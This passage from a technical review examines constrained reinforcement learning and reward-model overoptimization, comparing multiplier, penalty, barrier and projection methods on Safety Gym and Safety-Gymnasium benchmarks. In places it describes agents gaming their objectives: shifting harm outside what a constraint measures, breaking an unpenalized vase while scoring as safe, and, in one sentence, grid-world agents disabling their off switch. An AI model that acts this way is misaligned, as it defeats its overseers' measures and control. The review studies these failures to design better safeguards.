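A designer can also limit the proxy reward itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how similar the model's reply was to a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent. The researchers estimated true quality with an average of other text metrics.

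They first trained models on each reward alone to find its "proxy point", the value beyond which true quality falls. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate points. They then compared several ways of using these values:

- Keep the KL divergence low while both rewards equal their proxy points.
- Keep it low while both rewards are at least at their proxy points.
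- Maximize both rewards without exceeding either proxy point.

The first version ended with the highest quality, slightly ahead of the second. In the second, one reward kept rising past its proxy point. Both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights. The third was less successful, probably because maximizing a reward while capping it made training unstable. Setting the first version's thresholds 10% too high or too low reduced quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a search that adjusts the thresholds within a single run.

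All these versions need some access to true quality, because the proxy point cannot be found from the proxy reward alone. The experiment also used a small model, two rewards and automatic metrics in place of human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a learned reward model, found that a smooth bound on the multipliers kept them high for too long after the constraints were met, and replaced the bound with simple clipping. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies the optimistic updates described earlier to training with several reward models as constraints. Such methods can make training converge, but the designer still has to choose rewards and thresholds that reflect true quality.

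### When stricter limits still help

A limit on a known harm can still reduce total harm even if, as Laidlaw and colleagues also object, constraints only move the specification problem elsewhere. Suppose an agent removes some measured harm by shifting a share q of it outside what the constraint measures and avoiding the rest. If each shifted unit does k times as much damage as before, the limit reduces total harm when q·k is less than 1.

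In the factory example, the agent moves all the waste it removes to the second site, so the limit helps only if waste does less damage there. If moving a unit cost 6 instead of 3, the agent would avoid the waste and q would be zero. A designer can therefore make a limit more effective by making waste harder to move, such as by locking the gate to the second site, even without measuring what happens there.

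The agent also needs an incentive to do the task. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with penalties for violations that software can check. With penalties alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing avoids every penalty. The combination that reliably produced high success and almost no violations added a reward for the outcome, credit for following the rules, demonstrations of compliant behaviour and a gradual change in the training signals. The paper recommends penalizing harmful actions but never omissions.

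Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which an incomplete objective can still raise utility. The objective must include the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, the agent must not waste resources, and the state must stay close to where it started. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to pursue first because they start at 1 while the others start at 7. Once all four reach 5, the designer has to change the objective or stop the system. The same reasoning supports limiting the most serious known harms first and revising the limits as conditions change. This requires an agent that does not obstruct the revisions, unlike the grid-world agents that disabled their off switch.

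## What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks show

In theory, a fixed weight can leave the constrained quantity almost anywhere, a violation penalty leaves it at the limit or slightly over, an adaptive multiplier keeps it around the limit, a barrier keeps it within the limit, and a projection puts it at the limit. Researchers can test these predictions on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks. The results match the prediction for multipliers fairly well but not the one for barriers, and differences in tuning and code often matter as much as the form of the constraint.

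### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray et al., 2019) is a benchmark suite that measures whether agents respect safety constraints while they learn. It combines three robots (a simple point robot, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo) with three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box). Each combination has two levels with a safety constraint, which makes 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorize a safe route.

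An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to a total. Ray and colleagues limited the total to 25, so an agent may be in unsafe contact for up to 2.5% of an episode. Many later studies kept this limit.

They compared CPO, which solves a small constrained problem at each update, with adaptive multipliers added to PPO and TRPO. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, as percentages of the values for PPO without a constraint:

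| Method | Return | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 24% | 2.6% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 33% | 1.8% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% |

CPO earned much more reward but removed less than half of the excess. This contradicted the original CPO experiments, in which CPO stayed closer to the limit than a multiplier method did. Ray and colleagues attribute this to errors in CPO's approximations on their tasks, which they believe are harder than the original ones. They also left out the predictor of unsafe states that gave the original CPO a safety margin. They used three random seeds per task and warn that their hand-tuned results do not show the best each method can do.

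On Doggo's tasks, the multiplier methods kept the excess near 2% but earned only 0% and 5% of the unconstrained return. CPO earned 55%, but its excess was slightly larger than unconstrained PPO's.

### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym depended on a software package whose developers stopped updating it after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite and added more robots, camera-only tasks and multi-agent tasks. It also added tasks in which walking or swimming robots earn reward for moving fast but must stay within a speed limit. The SafePO library, released with the suite, contains 16 algorithms.

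The next table summarizes their results on 20 navigation tasks. PCPO is the projection-based variant of CPO.

| Method | Tasks over the limit | Average cost (limit = 1) | Average return (unconstrained PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a plain multiplier | 6 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 11 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| TRPO with a plain multiplier | 12 | 1.23 | 0.64 |
| CPO | 12 | 1.32 | 0.67 |
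| PCPO | 11 | 1.17 | 0.40 |

CPO is built on TRPO, so the fairest comparison is with TRPO plus a multiplier. In that comparison, the large gap seen in 2019 has almost disappeared. Replacing PPO with TRPO while keeping the plain multiplier doubled the number of tasks over the limit, so the underlying learning algorithm mattered more here than the form of the constraint.

Differences in code probably explain part of the change since 2019. Ji and colleagues compared SafePO with OpenAI's original code on four navigation tasks. CPO ended at 2.0 to 3.7 times the limit with the original code and at 1.1 to 1.8 times with SafePO. It also got less reward with SafePO on all four tasks, so the new version is more cautious rather than simply better.

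During training, PPO with a plain multiplier spent more time far above and far below the limit than CPO did, as the theory of delayed multipliers predicts. Ji and colleagues also found that PID control reduced the time far above the limit. However, the final cost was over the limit on more tasks with the PID version than with the plain one.

In the paper's results, not every method met the limit on the speed-limit tasks, although its text says they all did. The largest violation was by TRPO with a multiplier on the humanoid robot, at 2.38 times the limit.

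### How much return each level of cost allows

Training under a single limit gives only one point on the trade-off between return and cost. Spoor and colleagues mapped the curve for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with the point robot and four with speed limits. They trained PPO with 25 fixed weights, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. For each of two limits per task, they chose the best fixed weight and compared it with a plain adaptive multiplier and a PID multiplier. With ten seeds for every setting, this took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

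The slope of such a curve is the price λ*. The curves have different shapes:

- In PointCircle1, where the robot circles between walls, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then hardly at all.
- In PointButton1, the curve is close to a straight line.
- For the one-legged Hopper, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

These shapes determine how much a safety margin reduces return. Lowering the limit in PointCircle1 from 100 to 90 would reduce return very little, but lowering it from 15 to 5 would reduce it a lot. When the curve is straight, a fixed weight is as hard to set as in Problem B.

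Hopper's second steep stretch probably comes from imperfect training or from averaging over very different runs. The best achievable curve should not bend upward like this, because policies can be mixed.

The table shows average costs for five of the 16 combinations of task and limit, with returns in brackets:

| Task and limit | Chosen fixed weight | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
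| PointCircle1, 25 | 4.75 (45.2) | 19.94 (41.8) | 23.37 (46.1) |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 25.48 (23.8) | 25.52 (22.8) | 30.84 (24.7) |
| PointGoal1, 10 | 8.49 (5.8) | 9.06 (6.6) | 27.47 (22.3) |
| Ant, 25 | 0.52 (−2,602) | 27.75 (3,387) | 18.60 (3,332) |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 283.79 (4,089) | 315.36 (2,940) | 386.97 (3,366) |

In PointCircle1, the fixed weight left four fifths of the permitted cost unused, but its return was only 2% below that of the PID multiplier. On Ant, a fixed weight that was too strict ruined performance on the task.

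Over all 16 combinations, the plain multiplier kept closest to the limit:

| Method | Over the limit | Average cost as a share of the limit | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 7 of 16 | 2% to 127% | 2 of 16 |
| Plain multiplier | 4 of 16 | 78% to 111% | 7 of 16 |
| PID multiplier | 7 of 16 | 41% to 275% | 6 of 16 |

In the remaining case, PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. No update rule performed best in every case, and the best one often changed with the limit. On Hopper, for example, the plain multiplier performed best at a limit of 25 and the PID multiplier at 400.

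The fixed weights also produce the jumps that theory predicts. On HalfCheetah, costs range from 0 to about 1,000, and the chosen weight gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428. A spread that large is only possible if most runs ended near one extreme or the other. The average met the limit of 400, but a single run could have had a cost more than twice the limit.

The jumps may have been worse because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient, as Stooke and colleagues had done. With this rescaling, the penalty per unit of cost varies even when the weight is fixed. In Problem A, the two gradients would always have the same length, so any weight below 1 would send x to the unconstrained optimum of 2, and any weight above 1 would keep lowering x without end. Noise in the gradients softens this effect in real training.

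The weak PID results are little evidence about PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with no derivative term. That setting may have raised λ too slowly. Each update adds 0.0001 to λ for each unit of cost over the limit. If λ updates once per 20,000 steps, an excess of 17 raises it by only about 3 over the whole run. In PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the cost was still 17 over the limit at the end of the run.

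Spoor and colleagues recommend testing multiplier methods at several limits, including at least one on a steep part of the curve and one on a flat part. For PointGoal1, they suggest limits of 15 and 40.

### Twelve methods on nine tasks

In June 2026, Belouadah and colleagues published a wider comparison of their own method, CSPO, with 11 others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. Each run had 500 epochs of 20,000 steps, and the costs below come from the last 100 epochs.

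| Method | Where theory puts the cost | Tasks over the limit | Lowest and highest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplier (PPO) | Around the limit | 4 of 9 | 22.0 and 30.5 |
| PID multiplier (PPO) | Around it, with smaller swings | 4 of 9 | 21.4 and 32.7 |
| Violation penalty (EPO) | On the limit or slightly over | 1 of 9 | 10.9 and 25.2 |
| Logarithmic barrier (IPO) | Inside the limit | 8 of 9 | 23.8 and 34.7 |
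| Multiplier plus squared penalty (CSPO) | On the limit | 0 of 9 | 4.8 and 24.5 |

The two multiplier methods behave as expected, with costs on both sides of the limit. The penalty method, EPO, has costs below the limit and the barrier method, IPO, has costs above it, which is the reverse of what was expected. Large corrections could explain EPO's low costs, and the causes of barrier failure discussed earlier could explain IPO's high ones, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

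CPO exceeded the limit on Hopper, PointGoal and both car tasks, with costs between 26.9 and 33.3. Its linear estimate of the cost can produce such excesses, but does not explain why CPO stayed near 19 on Ant and Humanoid. *SteinGate* (2026), which tests another new method, also reports that CPO was close to or above its limit during training on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, while PCPO repeatedly crossed the limit.

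Belouadah and colleagues also measured how many epochs each method took to get back below the limit after a violation. Compared with the plain multiplier, PID control shortened the average violation on seven of the nine tasks, for instance from 21 epochs to 9 on Hopper. The augmented Lagrangian of Dai and colleagues shortened it on eight. Both results support the earlier argument that these methods add friction.

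However, PID control also led to more epochs over the limit on seven of the nine tasks. A likely reason is that damping keeps the cost close to the limit, where ordinary noise can push it over again. A designer who wants fewer violations would therefore need a safety margin even with a well-damped multiplier.

CSPO recovered fastest on six tasks. On all four navigation tasks, it had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. On HalfCheetah, it earned 2,008, while FOCOPS, an older method that combines multipliers with a projection, earned 2,871 and also met the limit.

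### What an average cost leaves out

Eckel and colleagues note that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy. A final average can hide violations during training. In the CSPO study, the plain multiplier ended at an average cost of 22.0 on PointGoal but exceeded the limit in about 112 of 500 epochs. Even CSPO, which averaged 18.0 on Humanoid, exceeded the limit in about 101 epochs.

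The average cost can also hide violations after training has settled. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the ADRC multiplier, tested PID multipliers on a swimming robot. The average cost was lower with TRPO than with PPO (21.3 versus 22.4), but the violation rate was higher (38% versus 28%).

*SB-TRPO* (2025) therefore reports the probability that an episode is safe. On the point robot's goal task, CPO had an average cost of only 9.3, yet 14% of its episodes were unsafe. Its average return was negative, so the agent also failed at the task.

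Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost over all of training. This average includes early accidents, but they acknowledge that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same average as a steady one. Also reporting the share of unsafe episodes would distinguish the two.

### Tuning, code and interested authors

Three studies tested PPO with the same two kinds of multiplier on PointGoal1 at a limit of 25. Their average final costs disagree about which kind is better:

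| Study | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 37.5 | 26.3 |
| Spoor and colleagues | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Belouadah and colleagues | 22.0 | 25.1 |

The returns differ even more. The PID multiplier earned 24.7 in the study by Spoor and colleagues and 6.4 in the one by Belouadah and colleagues. Spoor and colleagues trained for 3.5 times as long and used much larger networks, and the comparison does not show which difference was responsible. Because results can vary this much between studies, a gap of a few units of cost between two methods in a single study is weak evidence about the mathematical forms of their constraints.

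Results can vary almost as much within one paper. Zhang and colleagues report that, on a race-car task, TRPO with a plain multiplier exceeded the limit for 64% of training in their main comparison and 87% in a separate test.

Agreement between studies can also be misleading, because many share code. Spoor et al., Belouadah et al. and Zhang et al. all used the OmniSafe library, and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adapted its baselines from OmniSafe. If the library's version of IPO, a barrier method, had a poor default setting, IPO could do badly in several papers for the same reason.

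Most of these comparisons also come from researchers promoting their own methods. Belouadah and colleagues chose CSPO's main setting separately for navigation and movement tasks (0.3 and 0.85), but gave most of the rival methods one setting for all nine tasks. They also tried a rule that chooses CSPO's setting automatically, which controlled the cost about as well but did not consistently improve the return.

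The studies by Ji and colleagues and by Spoor and colleagues are more neutral, since they compare existing methods. The 2019 result on CPO is credible because Joshua Achiam, the lead author of CPO, co-wrote the benchmark paper that reported its poor performance.

### Harm that the benchmark does not count

All these scores use the benchmark's own cost function, so they don't measure harm that the function omits. In Safety Gym, the easier of the two constrained goal tasks includes a fragile vase, but the cost function doesn't penalize hitting it. An agent could therefore break the vase in every episode and still get a perfect safety score. Similarly, the matching box-pushing task has a pillar that the robot can hit without penalty.

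The cost function also treats different harms as equal. In the experiments by Ray and colleagues, a step has a cost of 1 whether the robot brushes against one object or hits several. Each step inside a hazard area also has a cost of 1, which creates an incentive to speed up, as described in the previous section.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite omits some kinds of constraint, such as those that matter when people work alongside AI, and that results in simulation may not carry over to real robots. Researchers could still learn more from the existing tasks by recording contacts that add nothing to the measured cost, such as those with the vase. If these contacts became more frequent as the limit tightened, the agent would be reducing its measured cost partly by causing unmeasured harm.
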